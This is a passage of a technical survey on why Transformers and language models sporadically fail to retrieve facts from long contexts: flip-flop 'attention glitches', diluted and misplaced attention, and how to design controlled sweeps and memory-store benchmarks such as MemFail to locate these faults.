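Away from the start of a string, the chance that 100 instructions pass without a write is $0.9^{100}$, or about 0.00003, in the training mix and $0.99^{100}$, or about 0.37, in the sparse mix. The ordinary test set, which uses the training mix, has 26,508 reads in 1,000 strings, and on average fewer than one of them comes after 100 instructions without a write. A model that always fails after such a gap could therefore still get a perfect score. The sparse test set has 353,875 reads in 100,000 strings, and about 93,000 of them come after a gap that long.

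The contrast is even greater than these figures suggest, because earlier reads also display the stored bit. A model can copy the answer from the last read instead of finding the last write. It loses this shortcut only when a long run of ignores separates the current read from both the last read and the last write. The chance of 100 ignores in a row is about 2 in 10 billion ($0.8^{100}$) in the training mix and about 0.13 ($0.98^{100}$) in the sparse one. Liu and colleagues trained their main model on 160,000 strings with about 4.2 million reads. Probably none of those reads came after 100 straight ignores, compared with about 34,000 reads in the sparse test.

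Dense strings are unusual in a different way, because the last write is nearly always close by but the model has to distinguish it from many older writes. A training string typically contains about 21 to 31 writes, so one with 115 would practically never appear.

### What the Transformers and the LSTM got right

The baseline model is a Transformer with 19 million parameters and six layers of eight attention heads each. The trained Transformers made no errors on ordinary strings, except in a few runs that had not finished learning. They made some errors on sparse and dense strings, although most answers were still right. Each of the two stress tests had more than 300,000 predictions, enough to detect errors that occur once in tens of thousands of reads.

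Error rates varied widely between models that differed only in their random starting point or the order of their training data. They also rose and fell during a single training run while accuracy on ordinary strings stayed flat. Liu and colleagues therefore trained the baseline 500 times and most variants at least 25 times, for a total of 10,625 Transformers. D'Amour and colleagues had seen the same pattern in BERT models, which scored almost the same on ordinary tests but very differently on stress tests.

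For comparison, Liu and colleagues trained an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads one symbol at a time and carries a fixed-size internal state forward. It had one layer and 133,000 parameters, and was trained on a twentieth of the data. It made no errors on either stress test in any of 100 runs. An LSTM can hold the bit in its state until the next write, so it doesn't have to search the string for the last one, and 200 ignores are no harder than two. Liu and colleagues caution that it could still fail over much longer distances. One bit is also the easiest load for a fixed-size state, so the result is little evidence of how well an LSTM would remember a thousand facts from a conversation.

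Some networks that carry a state forward also fall short of the LSTM. *The UNDO Flip-Flop* (2026) reports that a one-layer Mamba-2, a more recent design of this kind, answered every read correctly on strings like those in training but only 96.25% of reads on strings from outside the training distribution. A two-layer version reached 99.05%.

The Transformer result has held up in at least one repetition. *Investigating Recurrent Transformers with Dynamic Halt* (2024) trained a plain Transformer three times on strings of the same length and mix. Its average accuracy was at least 99.9% in four of six test conditions, but about 90% and 84% in the other two.

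### Diluted attention

When a Transformer reaches a read, each attention head gives every earlier position $j$ a score $z_j$. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one:

$$a_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

The head's output is the average of what the positions contain, using these weights. The most direct way for a head to solve the task is to put nearly all its weight on the latest write.

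The Transformers made errors on dense strings, where the write is close, and did much better than chance on long gaps. Liu and colleagues therefore reject the explanation that the models use only the last few dozen symbols and guess when the write is further back.

Their first proposed mechanism is dilution. Softmax never gives a position a weight of exactly zero, so many positions with low scores can together outweigh the right one. If every score lies between $-\sigma$ and $\sigma$, the largest possible weight on any one of $T$ positions is

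$$\frac{1}{1+(T-1)\,e^{-2\sigma}},$$

which shrinks toward zero as $T$ grows. Researchers knew about this limit before 2023, and *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) later developed the theory further.

The formula alone doesn't explain the flip-flop errors, because the test strings are no longer than the training strings. Liu and colleagues point out that a model can learn to cancel the contents of ignored positions, however much weight they receive. The latest write then competes only with older writes, and dense strings contain more of them.

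A hypothetical head shows how much this can matter. Suppose it scores the latest write 3 points above every older write, and neither ignores nor earlier reads contribute anything. Each older write then has $e^{-3}$, or about one twentieth, of the weight of the latest write. The head gives the wrong answer if older writes of the opposite bit outnumber those of the same bit by more than 20. With 25 older writes, as near the end of a typical training string, at least 23 would have to hold the opposite bit, which happens about once in 100,000 reads. An ordinary test with 26,508 reads would probably miss this error. With 114 older writes, as near the end of a dense string of the same length, 68 opposite bits are enough, and the error rate rises to about 2.5%.

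### Confident attention to the wrong position

A head that put all its weight on the highest-scoring position would avoid dilution, but that position can be the wrong one. A head needs some information about position to tell the latest write from earlier ones. Suppose it gives writes a fixed bonus and adds a little to each position's score for every step closer to the end of the string. The latest write then scores higher than all older writes. But ignores near the end also get a higher score for their position, and if the latest write is far enough back, one of them will outscore it.

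Suppose this happens once the write is more than 150 instructions back. A read with a gap that long appears, on average, once in every four training runs of 160,000 strings, so training would almost never correct the flaw. In the sparse test, a read far enough into the string has a $0.99^{150}$, or about 22%, chance of such a gap.

Liu and colleagues prove a related result for a one-layer model that encodes position as a steadily growing number. The score then includes a term that multiplies the position of the read by the position of the candidate. If the term's coefficient is positive, recent but irrelevant symbols eventually outscore a distant write. If it is negative, an old write eventually outscores a newer one. Only a coefficient of exactly zero works for strings of every length, and training on short strings does little to push the coefficient to exactly zero. They also observed the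 drift in a one-layer model trained on strings of length 500. On a string of length 834 with two writes, the model first attended to the latest write, but by the end it attended to recent, irrelevant symbols.

In slides for a February 2025 talk, Liu and colleagues link the errors on dense strings to dilution and the errors on sparse strings to wrong positions. The link is plausible, but their evidence from trained models is thin, and they call it preliminary. Attention weights can be misleading in models with several layers. Some of the models put most of their attention on the wrong symbol and still gave the right answer, because later steps discarded what that symbol contributed.

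Changing the mechanism and seeing whether the errors disappear is a better test than looking at weights. In *Understanding Attention Glitches with Threshold Relative Attention*, Opper, Fernandez and colleagues attribute the flip-flop failures to two similar causes: attention cannot fully remove irrelevant information, and learned preferences about position can raise the score of an irrelevant symbol. Their modified attention addresses both. As *TRA* (2025) describes in more detail, it blocks some positions by replacing their scores with a huge negative number before the softmax, which makes their weights effectively zero.

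### Repairs to the attention mechanism

Attention sharpening adds a penalty during training when a head spreads its weight over many positions. It cut errors about tenfold, but the remaining errors suggest that dilution is not the only cause. Some sharpened heads put their full weight on the wrong write, such as the first one in the string.

Liu and colleagues tried many other changes. Randomly blanking out half of each symbol's internal representation during training, a technique called dropout, reduced errors on sparse strings about a hundredfold. Using fixed position codes instead of learned ones helped most on dense strings. Few changes helped with both kinds of string. More training on the usual mix improved accuracy on sparse strings but worsened it on dense ones, and error rates did not consistently rise or fall with model size. Even the best combination of these changes left some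 errors.

The later paper *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) suggests why sharpening attention has limits. It varies the temperature, which divides the scores before the softmax, so a lower temperature gives sharper attention. On a task with tables of cards, the best fixed temperature for 8 cards failed at 48 cards and above. Lowering the temperature as the number of competing items grew solved this, and a temperature of zero removes dilution entirely. But no temperature can help when the scores are wrong, because sharpening preserves their order. This matches the distinction between dilution and wrong positions in the flip-flop task.

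Other designs replace softmax or build in a preference for certain positions. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) uses a function that can give irrelevant positions a weight of exactly zero, so attention need not spread out as the input grows. *Recency Biased Causal Attention for Time-series Forecasting* (2025) finds that the right built-in preference for recent positions can be enough for a two-layer Transformer to handle the flip-flop test. That preference suits a task where the correct answer is always the latest write, but it would be less useful to an assistant asked about a user's first address.

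### Training on the rare strings

Liu and colleagues' simplest repair was to train the baseline on an equal mix of moderate, sparse and dense strings. (They give the share of ignores in the moderate strings as 90% in one place and 80% in another.) Training on this mix reduced errors far more than any other change to the Transformers, and in 6 of 25 runs the tests detected no errors.

The other 19 runs still produced errors, even though training now included every kind of string in the test. The six runs without errors could still be imperfect, because a model that errs once in a million reads would make no errors on the sparse and dense tests, which together have about 700,000 predictions, about half the time.

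After this training, the sparse and dense strings no longer show how a model handles unfamiliar input. A tester would need a new distribution, such as one with 99.9% ignores or one in which writes come in bursts separated by long gaps. The repair also depends on knowing which inputs are rare and being able to generate more of them. With flip-flop strings, a tester can generate them by changing one probability, but ordinary conversation has no such setting.

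### The link to errors in large language models

Liu and colleagues call these sporadic failures "attention glitches". They suggest that similar glitches in large language models cause some of the cases where a model contradicts information in its own prompt. They did not test this, and their main models differed considerably from large language models. They were small even for 2023, were trained only on flip-flop strings and had to answer immediately. A model that wrote down the current value after every instruction would always have a fresh copy one step back. Liu and colleagues reply that a single step of written reasoning may depend on several internal lookups, which the written text would not help with.

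The researchers gave some pretrained models an English version of the task, in which Alice turns a light on or off while Bob eats fruit. Accuracy fell as the text grew longer for models from GPT-2 up to the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX. The 2025 slides add scores of about 50% for GPT-4o and 90% for o1 on flip-flop strings, from only 10 trials. Nine correct answers out of ten are compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%, and newer models have replaced both GPT-4o and o1. A poor score on the task would not establish a memory failure, because the model might have misunderstood the instructions.

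The hypothesis is hard to test partly because Liu and colleagues define a glitch broadly, as any failure of an attention-based network to retrieve one particular item perfectly. Under that definition, almost any misreported fact from a prompt might count. Recent studies of open models, whose internals researchers can inspect, provide evidence about the narrower claim that large models make these errors because their attention is diluted or in the wrong place.

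*When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest support. One of its tasks is close to a flip-flop string with more than two possible values. The prompt assigns a variable several values in turn and ends with a question about the current one. Qwen2.5-7B gave an old value of the same variable in 331 of its 333 errors. In a related test with dialogues about changing preferences, when the model gave an old value, the current one was usually still recoverable from its internal state. The share of attention on old values rather than the current one was 19.4 percentage points higher in failures than in correct answers, after adjusting for prompt length.

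A difference in attention could be a side effect of the error, so Guo and colleagues also removed the attention heads that favoured old values in Pythia-160M, a much smaller model. This corrected 38.4% of the old-value errors in examples they had not used to choose the heads, compared with 8.7% when they removed random heads from the same layers. In larger models, steering attention toward the current value corrected most such errors when the question asked for that value directly. In their mathematical account, which is close to dilution, several old values with scores near the current value's can together receive more attention than it does, as the older writes do in the invented head above.

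In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) find a similar failure over longer distances. With 1,024 filler tokens after each of two assignments, Qwen2.5-3B reported the first variable's value correctly in 0 of 400 trials. When the prompt repeated the correct assignment every 128 tokens, the model was right in 399 of 400. Like an earlier read in a flip-flop string, the repetition gives the model a closer copy of the value. A closer copy would help whether attention was diluted or misplaced, so the result is evidence of a retrieval problem but doesn't show which kind.

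*Attention Dispersion as a Diagnostic Signal for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (More and Pawar, 2026) offers weaker evidence. In it, measures of how widely attention spreads predicted wrong answers to maths problems slightly better than the models' output probabilities did. This is a correlation in two small models, and hard problems might cause both the spread and the errors.

*Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (Gong, 2026) provides the main evidence against the narrower claim. Gong tested 15 language models, with up to 14 billion parameters, on the N-back task, in which the model must identify whether each letter in a series matches the one $N$ places earlier. When models missed a match, their most important attention heads were usually still on the right letter. They were elsewhere in only 16% of misses for $N=2$, 7% for $N=3$ and 8% for $N=4$. Sharpening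 these heads raised d′, a measure of how well a model separates matches from non-matches, by a median of only 0.05, while partly erasing the identity of the other letters raised it by 0.60. In these models, attention mostly found the right item, but information about other items interfered with the decision.

Gong also trained small Transformers from scratch and found that imprecise attention did limit those with one layer, but a second layer removed the limit. Proofs about one-layer models, including those by Liu and colleagues and by Guo and colleagues, may therefore not apply to deeper ones. The flip-flop errors occurred in six-layer models, so the evidence for them doesn't depend on these proofs.

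The two sets of results may be compatible. An N-back series had only 24 letters, with the target two to four places back, while a dense flip-flop string has over a hundred writes and some of Guo and colleagues' prompts had 256 old values. A model may attend to the right item when there are few competing items but not when there are many. To test this, researchers could run both tasks on the same model, vary the number of competing items, and record where the model attends on each error. Researchers outside the companies can record attention only in open models, so it remains unknown whether attention glitches cause errors in the leading closed models.

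## Designing edge cases for long contexts

A tester can test a model on ordinary language instead of flip-flop strings by writing passages that differ in only one property. This experiment, called a controlled sweep, measures how far the property has to change before accuracy falls.

### Building a controlled sweep

The tester starts with $n$ base cases, each with a fact, a question about it and some surrounding text. For each level $\ell$ of the chosen property, the tester makes a version $x_i^{(\ell)}$ of every case $i$ and calculates the share of right answers:

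$$\hat a(\ell)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v\big(x_i^{(\ell)},f\big)$$

A plot of $\hat a$ against $\ell$ shows whether accuracy falls gradually, drops suddenly or stays constant. Because every level uses the same cases, the tester can compare two levels question by question, as they would compare two systems on a benchmark.

Varying one property of a test conversation can change others. For example, if a tester adds more changes to a user's locker code, the conversation also gets longer. The tester can hold everything else fixed by replacing lines of small talk with the extra changes, so that the conversation stays at 320 lines and the current code stays on line 200.

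The sweep needs an easy level that the model should nearly always get right. Without one, a low score could mean that the model misunderstood the question or the answer format. The tester also needs to know what score a model could get without using the text properly. *LEAPS*, a set of long-context tests (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026), includes a task about counting coins in piles. In an early version, additions and removals were equally likely, so a model could score well by repeating the starting counts. The researchers fixed this by giving each pile its own tendency to grow or shrink.

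The number of cases limits how small a drop in accuracy the sweep can detect. A system that answers all fifteen of fifteen cases correctly could still have a true error rate of up to 18%. To detect a fall in accuracy from 95% to 85% four times out of five, a tester needs about 140 separate cases per level, or usually fewer if both levels use the same cases.

It helps to record which wrong answer the model gives. Guo and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B 783 questions about changing preferences, once with free answers and once as multiple choice. Accuracy was almost the same, at 69% and 71%, but errors based on old preferences made up 82% of the total with free answers and only 29% with multiple choice. A judge model assigned many of the free-answer labels, so the 82% is approximate. A tester who used multiple choice and looked only at accuracy would have missed the main failure in free answers.

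### Position of the fact

In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Nelson Liu and colleagues placed the passage containing an answer at different points among other passages. The models they tested did best when that passage was near the beginning or end of the prompt and worse when it was in the middle. Only the order of the text changed between versions, so the design isolates the effect of position.

*Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open model, with 40 of the original questions and 20 passages per prompt. The model answered 52.5% of the questions correctly when the right passage came first, and between 32.5% and 40% when it came fifth, tenth, fifteenth or last, so only the first position helped.

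These gaps are five to eight questions wide. Even if the model lost five questions and gained none, McNemar's test would give $p = 0.06$, so the smallest gap could be due to chance. The experiment also lacks an easy level, such as a run with the right passage alone. The model got nearly half the questions wrong with the passage in the best position, and that run would have shown how many of those it could answer at all.

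In a second sweep, Ghaffari and colleagues kept the right passage first and changed the number of passages after it. Accuracy was 55% with 10 passages, 52.5% with 20 and 55% with 30. Adding passages in front of the right one would have changed its position as well as the length, so a drop could have come from either.

Simple lookups no longer reveal positions in a long text where the strongest models often fail. Yen and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash on tasks such as finding the value stored under a given key in 512,000 tokens of text. All scored close to the maximum, so they are unlikely to fail often in any one region of the text. Gemma 4 31B, an open model, scored 99.1% on the same kind of task at 128,000 tokens.

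The position of a decoy can matter too, at least in smaller models. In dialogues where a user had changed a preference, Guo and colleagues added a later message that mentioned the old choice and said it no longer applied. Moving this message closer to the question raised the share of old values in Qwen2.5-7B's answers from 14.8% to 36.7%. GPT-4o gave no old values in either version.

### Decoys that resemble the fact

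Ghaffari and colleagues use "context poisoning" to mean a loss of accuracy caused by adding text that does not change the right answer. In their decoy experiment, one sentence gives a random secret code, other sentences surround it, and the question asks for the code. Gemma-3-4B-IT was the only model they tested this way. They compared distractors of three kinds:

| Distractors | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
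| Unrelated sentences | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Codes with another label, such as "backup code" | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| The true sentence with a different number | 0% | 7% | 0% |

They then replaced some of the unrelated sentences with near-identical ones, keeping the total at 50 distractors, and ran 15 trials at each level. The last row of this table, which is not from their paper, gives the number of right answers to expect from a model that picks one of the codes at random.

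| Near-identical decoys | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 35 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers out of 15 | 15 | 10 | 5 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Expected from guessing | 15 | 7.5 | 5 | 3.8 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

One decoy cut accuracy by a third and two cut it by two thirds. These drops don't necessarily show a severe memory failure, because the decoys had the same wording as the true sentence except for the number. The question therefore has no single right answer, like the earlier question about a woman with two phone numbers. Over the eight levels with decoys, guessing would give 21.5 right answers on average, with a standard deviation of 3.8. The model gave 26, which is consistent with guessing.

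A stronger model would face the same problem, because the answer key accepts only one code and the best response would point out that the text gives several. Some of Gemma's answers listed several codes, and a checker that looks for the true code anywhere in the answer would mark such a list correct.

The "backup code" row is better evidence because its question has one right answer. Gemma-3-4B-IT made no errors with as many as 100 of these decoys. To find out where it starts to fail, a tester could make the decoys' labels more like the real one in steps. If the question asks for the code to the north gate, the decoys could give codes for the boathouse, then for the south gate, then for the north gate's old keypad. Before running the model, someone should read only the fact and its decoys and try to answer the question. If they can't, the case isn't valid. The tester can write these decoys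 by hand or, as a later section describes, have a program search for the most damaging ones.

Ghaffari and colleagues also tested stronger models, all from 2025, on questions with one right answer. Each prompt contained 300 records, or about 20,000 tokens, and asked for a detail such as the castle of Stannis Baratheon, a character in *A Song of Ice and Fire*. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 made no errors when the other records were about unrelated objects. When every record had the form "X's castle is Y", Claude Sonnet 4 answered 32 of 36 questions correctly and GPT-4.1 answered 58 of 60. When the other characters shared the surname Baratheon, Claude Sonnet 4 made no errors and GPT-4.1 made one.

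The paper calls Claude's drop statistically significant, based on resampling the questions. But with only four questions lost and none gained, McNemar's test gives $p = 0.125$. More than a third of the calls to Claude also failed for technical reasons, and the hardest prompts may be overrepresented among the failures. A third model, Gemma 3 12B, appeared to do worse, but its server rejected 96% of the prompts. Using invented characters would also have made the test stronger, since a model that learned in training that Stannis holds Dragonstone can answer without reading the records.

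In another experiment, GPT-4o had to find one fact among several similar statements in text from a novel. It answered 10 of 10 questions correctly with 100 surrounding sentences and 8 of 10 with each of 300, 500 and 1,000. If length made no difference, all six errors would still fall in the three longer lengths about 15% of the time, so the experiment needed far more than ten trials per length to test for an effect.

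MRCR provides clearer evidence that models have trouble with similar items. In this test, a conversation contains several nearly identical requests, and the model must reproduce the reply to one of them, clearly identified by its order, such as the second. In the version Yen and colleagues used, which had four such requests, Gemma 4 31B's score fell from 91.1% at 8,000 tokens to 62.8% at 128,000. Its score on simple lookups fell by less than a point over the same range.

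Ghaffari and colleagues offer a theory of why similar text does more harm than long text. A fact competes for attention with whichever distractor happens to get the highest score. If the scores of $N$ distractors are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, the highest is roughly

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N},$$

or $2.4\sigma$ for 20 distractors and $3.0\sigma$ for 100. A fact with a fixed score will eventually lose to one of them, but the maximum grows slowly, and only distractors whose scores come close to the fact's are a threat. The real scores they measured in two open models were neither exactly normal nor always independent, though in Llama-3-8B the highest score was within 7% of the prediction.

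The results for unrelated text are consistent with this. Gemma-3-4B-IT still made no errors with 400 unrelated sentences. On 100 questions that each required two passages, GPT-4.1 scored 66% at 4,000 tokens, 65% at 32,000 and 57% at 512,000. Cutting the longest prompts to the 192 passages that best matched the question raised the score to 64%, but this gain could be due to chance ($p = 0.09$).

### Repeated updates to the same fact

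*Unable to Forget* (Wang and Sun, 2025) introduced PI-LLM, a test named after proactive interference, the psychological term for older memories getting in the way of newer ones. The prompt repeatedly updates the values of a set of keys. "Fruit" might be pear, then fig, then plum, with updates to other keys in between. The model must then give the last value of each key. As the number of updates per key rose, accuracy fell steadily, and the models tended to answer with earlier values. The current values were close to the question, so distance alone could not explain the errors.

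Guo and colleagues separated updates from length by comparing prompts with the same number of lines. Qwen2.5-7B was nearly perfect at every length when the value never changed. With earlier values present, its accuracy on 100 prompts per setting was:

| Lines in the prompt | 2 old values | 8 old values |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 91% | 51% |
| 40 | 85% | 45% |
| 80 | 70% | 38% |

Increasing the number of old values from two to eight hurt performance more than making the prompt four times as long. A longer prompt hurt performance only when there were old values the model could confuse with the current one.

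Stronger models tolerated more updates. In 320-line prompts with 64 old values, GPT-4o answered 7 of 50 prompts with an old value, and Qwen2.5-72B did so on 11. Both were right every time when the value didn't change. With 256 old values, GPT-4o gave an old one on 32 of 36 prompts, even when it could reason briefly before answering. GPT-5 and a Gemini model answered all 36 correctly, so a plain list of updates is no longer a hard test for reasoning models.

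A sweep of updates can have the same flaw as the secret-code experiment. In Guo and colleagues' original dialogues, a user who had changed a preference sometimes later said "I am still thinking about" the old one, which a reader could take as a change of mind. With such a message near the question, Qwen2.5-7B gave an old value in 75.5% to 94.5% of dialogues, depending on the other settings. When they reworded the message to say that the choice was a past one, the rate fell to 25.5%. The ambiguous wording had caused much, but not all, of the apparent failure.

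*Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering* (Guo and Guo, 2026) reached a different conclusion about updates. Its prompts are access logs in which a service gains, loses and regains permission to use a resource, and the model must judge whether the service may use it now. The logs in each pair differ only in the order of two events or in one detail, which reverses the right answer. This is a contrastive evaluation, as D'Amour and colleagues use the term. Guo and Guo measured AUC, the probability that a model rates a case it should approve above one it should refuse; guessing gives 0.5. Raising the number of events about the service in question from 3 to 17 changed AUC by less than 0.02 in two Qwen models, with a margin of error of about 0.05. Adding events about other services and lengthening the log each lowered AUC by 0.07 to 0.13.

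Differences between the tasks may explain the conflict. In the value tests, every update adds another wrong answer for the model to choose. An access log has only two possible answers, however often permission changes, so a model that picks one of the service's events at random is right about half the time with 3 events or with 17. The surrounding text also differs, because the extra lines in an access log are decoys that record permissions for other services, while Guo and colleagues used unrelated lines. The access log experiment treats adding these decoys as an increase in length, but Guo and colleagues would treat it partly as an increase in similarity.

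All these tests keep every value in the context window. Stale facts in a memory store require other tests.

### Word overlap between the question and the fact

If a text says "Mira has a peanut allergy" and the question is "Who has a peanut allergy?", a model can find the answer by matching words. If the question is "Who should avoid the satay?", the model has to know that satay sauce usually contains peanuts and use that knowledge to find the right sentence among thousands.

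*NoLiMa* (2025) tested models on texts of increasing length, using questions that share almost no words with the fact needed to answer them. Models that did well on short texts did much worse on longer ones, even at lengths well below their advertised context limits. The short texts served as the easy level and showed that the models knew the connection between question and fact, so ignorance of it could not explain the later errors.

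To separate the effects of word overlap and length, a tester needs four versions of each case: matching and non-matching words, each in a short and a long text. A model that fails only on the long text with non-matching words has trouble finding facts without matching words. If it also fails on the short one, it may lack the knowledge of what satay is. The tester can make the search harder by adding a decoy such as "Jonas brought the satay", which repeats the question's main word without answering it. Jia and Liang's added sentences exploited the same reliance on matching words.

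The 2026 models have near-perfect lookup scores, but the lookup questions repeat the key they ask about, so the scores do not show that the models have overcome this problem. Evaluators whose users will phrase questions in their own words should run the low-overlap version on the model they plan to use.

### Tracking a state that keeps changing

In state tracking, the model has to work out the answer by applying a series of changes to a starting state, whereas in the sweeps of position, decoys and word overlap, the answer appears somewhere in the text. Yen and colleagues built six state-tracking tasks. In one, the prompt describes 100 tables, each with three balls hidden under five cups, and then lists swaps of two cups at a time. The question asks where the balls on one table end up, which a person with pen and paper could work out at any length. Only about one swap in 100 involves that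 table, but missing one can make the answer wrong.

At 512,000 tokens, the five commercial models that did well on lookups often scored no better than a naive baseline on three of the tasks: the cups, the coins and a simulated market in which the model must track buy and sell orders. The baseline guesses at random for the cups and repeats the starting counts for the coins.

The decline begins much earlier. Yen and colleagues express each score as a number of standard deviations above or below the mean for the same task over all models and lengths up to 128,000 tokens. These are averages over the six tasks:

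| Model | 8,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.07 | 1.28 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.04 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.04 | 0.52 |
| Naive baseline | −0.16 | −0.40 |

The three models score almost the same at 8,000 tokens but very differently at 128,000, so a short test would not have helped anyone choose between them.

One variation of the coin task shows that swaps are harder to track than additions and removals. A model can add up additions and removals in any order, but swapping two piles changes which pile every later instruction refers to. When Yen and colleagues raised the share of swaps from 10% to 90%, scores fell by as much as half at shorter lengths in the four models they tried. At 128,000 tokens, the models scored around 60% on both versions, but because the task gives partial credit, repeating the starting counts would have scored higher.

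The models had to do all this without running code, and the thinking models had a limited number of reasoning tokens. Some open models tried to write out every swap and ran out of space. An agent that could write a short program would find the cup task easy, so the results apply only to models that can't run code.

Guo and colleagues found a similar weakness using warehouse and software-release logs. Each log has 2,048 operations that move items among 16 slots, but some operations do not count because they were aborted or were only tests. When asked what a given slot held at the end, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18. In nine of its 22 failures, Opus reached the output limit before finishing. In a full-evidence condition, a control that supplies all the evidence needed to answer, the researchers gave each model the final contents of the slots.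 Both models then answered all 40 questions correctly, so they understood the questions but failed to work through the history.

In Guo and Guo's access-log tests, the breaking point depends heavily on the model. Qwen2.5-14B's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on cases to approve and cases to refuse) fell from 83% after 8 events to 48% after 256, which is no better than guessing. The much larger gpt-oss-120b still scored 95% after 256 events and 87% after 1,024. When it received the current state instead of the 1,024-event log, it scored 99%.

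The errors also lean toward refusal. In logs of 64 events, Qwen2.5-14B wrongly refused 11 of 19 requests when a service had lost permission and then regained it. A test with only withdrawn permissions would have missed this weakness, because refusing would always have been correct.

### The objection that such inputs are artificial

Few people change a preference 64 times or follow thousands of cup swaps, so these failures may not matter in use. Some of the evidence supports this doubt. Guo and colleagues wrote 24 scenarios that are more realistic, in which a model has to make a booking or a schedule after a series of changing instructions. Given the full history, four reasoning models each chose the best action in 88 to 95 of 96 attempts. The researchers also checked two tests built by others for errors in which a model gives an earlier state of the right item. These made up 25.9% of errors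 in one test and 1.4% in the other, compared with nearly all of Qwen2.5-7B's errors in their own sweep. They say their results on constructed inputs are not estimates of how often deployed agents fail.

Artificial inputs are useful because natural text mixes several causes of error. In a year of conversation, a fact from the first month is far from the question, may have changed since, has many similar facts around it, and comes up later in different words. If the model gets it wrong, any of these could be the reason, and each calls for a different remedy. Clearer labels might help a model that confuses similar facts, but they wouldn't help one that can't work through a series of changes. Because it changes only one property, a sweep can separate the two problems.

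Artificial tasks vary in how well they predict performance on realistic ones. Yen and colleagues found that 23 models ranked fairly similarly on most of their state-tracking tasks, including some built from real software projects. Part of this agreement probably reflects the general gap between strong and weak models. Results on the cup task, the most artificial of the set, had little correlation with results on any of the others, so a poor score on it is weak evidence that a model will struggle with code.

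An evaluator with access to users' conversations can check whether a failure matters by counting how often facts change and how many similar facts surround them. Real conversations can also serve as the base cases for a sweep. The evaluator edits only the lines that set the number of updates or the wording of the decoys, which makes the input more natural while keeping control over what causes a failure.

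## Designing edge cases for memory stores and locating the fault

When a model has the whole conversation in its context window, a wrong answer must come from how it reads or reasons. With a memory store, the system may also have lost the relevant fact earlier, when summarizing, storing or retrieving it. Each fault needs a different fix, so a useful edge case for a store also shows where the fact was lost.

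### Faults at each stage

Garg and colleagues name typical failures for each step of a store's work and for the model that reads the retrieved entries:

| Stage | Example of a fault |
|---|---|
| Summary | "Deathly allergic to peanuts" becomes "allergic to peanuts" |
| Storage | The user says that Dan now hates pizza, but the store still says he likes it |
| Storage | The store rejects "Dan likes burgers" because it seems to contradict "Dan likes pizza" |
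| Retrieval | The store holds the right entry, but the search returns a similar one that doesn't help |
| Reasoning | The model receives the right entry and gives an answer that conflicts with it |

A store that overwrites readily will delete old facts that are compatible with new ones, and one that seldom overwrites will keep stale facts. A tester needs to include both changed and compatible facts, because a test containing only changed facts would favour frequent overwriting, and one containing only compatible facts would favour keeping everything.

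### The five MemFail datasets

Garg and colleagues built the MemFail benchmark around these faults. They generated its five datasets with language models and checked every example by hand.

| Dataset | What the store receives | What the question asks | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional-Facts (Easy) | A short essay with a rule about someone's behaviour in one sentence | Whether the person would do it in a given situation | 100 |
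| Conditional-Facts (Hard) | An essay with the rule spread over three sentences | The same | 100 |
| Coexisting-Facts | Two to five preferences of one kind, each in its own conversation | Advice that requires all of them | 100 |
| Persona-Retrieval | An essay of 10 to 15 sentences about a named person | A detail about that person, or about somebody else | 300 |
| Long-Hop | Two to four linked facts, each in its own conversation | The end of the chain, given its beginning | 92 |

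In the hard version of Conditional-Facts, one sentence describes a habit, another describes the circumstances, and a third hints that they go together, with unrelated sentences in between. A store that saves isolated facts may keep the habit and lose the hint. Garg and colleagues attribute any gap between the easy and hard versions to spreading the rule across sentences, because both versions use the same people and conditions. But the questions must differ too, since the right answer is "yes" for 32 of the easy questions and 49 of the hard ones.

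Coexisting-Facts tests whether a memory store wrongly overwrites facts that can all be true at once. In one example, a user mentions in separate conversations that she often wears a fedora, likes beanies on cold days and wears a bucket hat in the sun. She then asks which hats to pack for a week of mixed weather. A good answer names all three. Some stores keep each preference in its own entry. If a question needs five preferences and the search returns five entries, any irrelevant result then takes the place of a preference the answer needs.

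Long-Hop targets stores that search by similarity to the question, as most do. One set of facts says that Carlos adores rainy afternoons, that rainy afternoons prompt him to bake banana bread, and that banana bread makes him post cheerful photos. The question asks what he ends up doing on the afternoons he adores. In a recorded failure, the search returned the first fact and an irrelevant one about another person's scarves. Nothing in the question resembles banana bread or photos, so the search had little chance of finding the other two facts.

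Persona-Retrieval has two weaknesses that a tester copying its design should avoid. First, about 52% of its questions name somebody other than the person in the essay, and the model should decline to answer them. A model with an empty store could get more than half of the dataset right by declining every time, so the two kinds of question need separate scores. Second, the 100 essays draw on a pool of only 30 names, so names repeat. According to the instructions for the judge model, one store may hold several people with the same name. If it holds two people called Yuki Tanaka, a question about which food to avoid serving her may have more than one right answer.

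None of MemFail's five datasets changes a fact after the store has saved it, so a store could do well on all of them without ever updating an entry. Garg and colleagues do list the stale entry about Dan and pizza among the possible faults.

### Four checks in a fixed order

The test sends each essay or fact to the store in its own conversation. When a question comes, the store returns its best $k$ entries, and GPT-5-mini answers from them. The same model then serves as the judge. It sees the original fact, everything in the store and the entries that the search returned. For each memory the question requires, it goes through four checks:

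1. Does the store contain the memory in any form? If not, the fault is a storage error.
2. Does the stored version keep the critical details? If not, it is a summary error.
3. Did the search return it? If not, it is a retrieval error.
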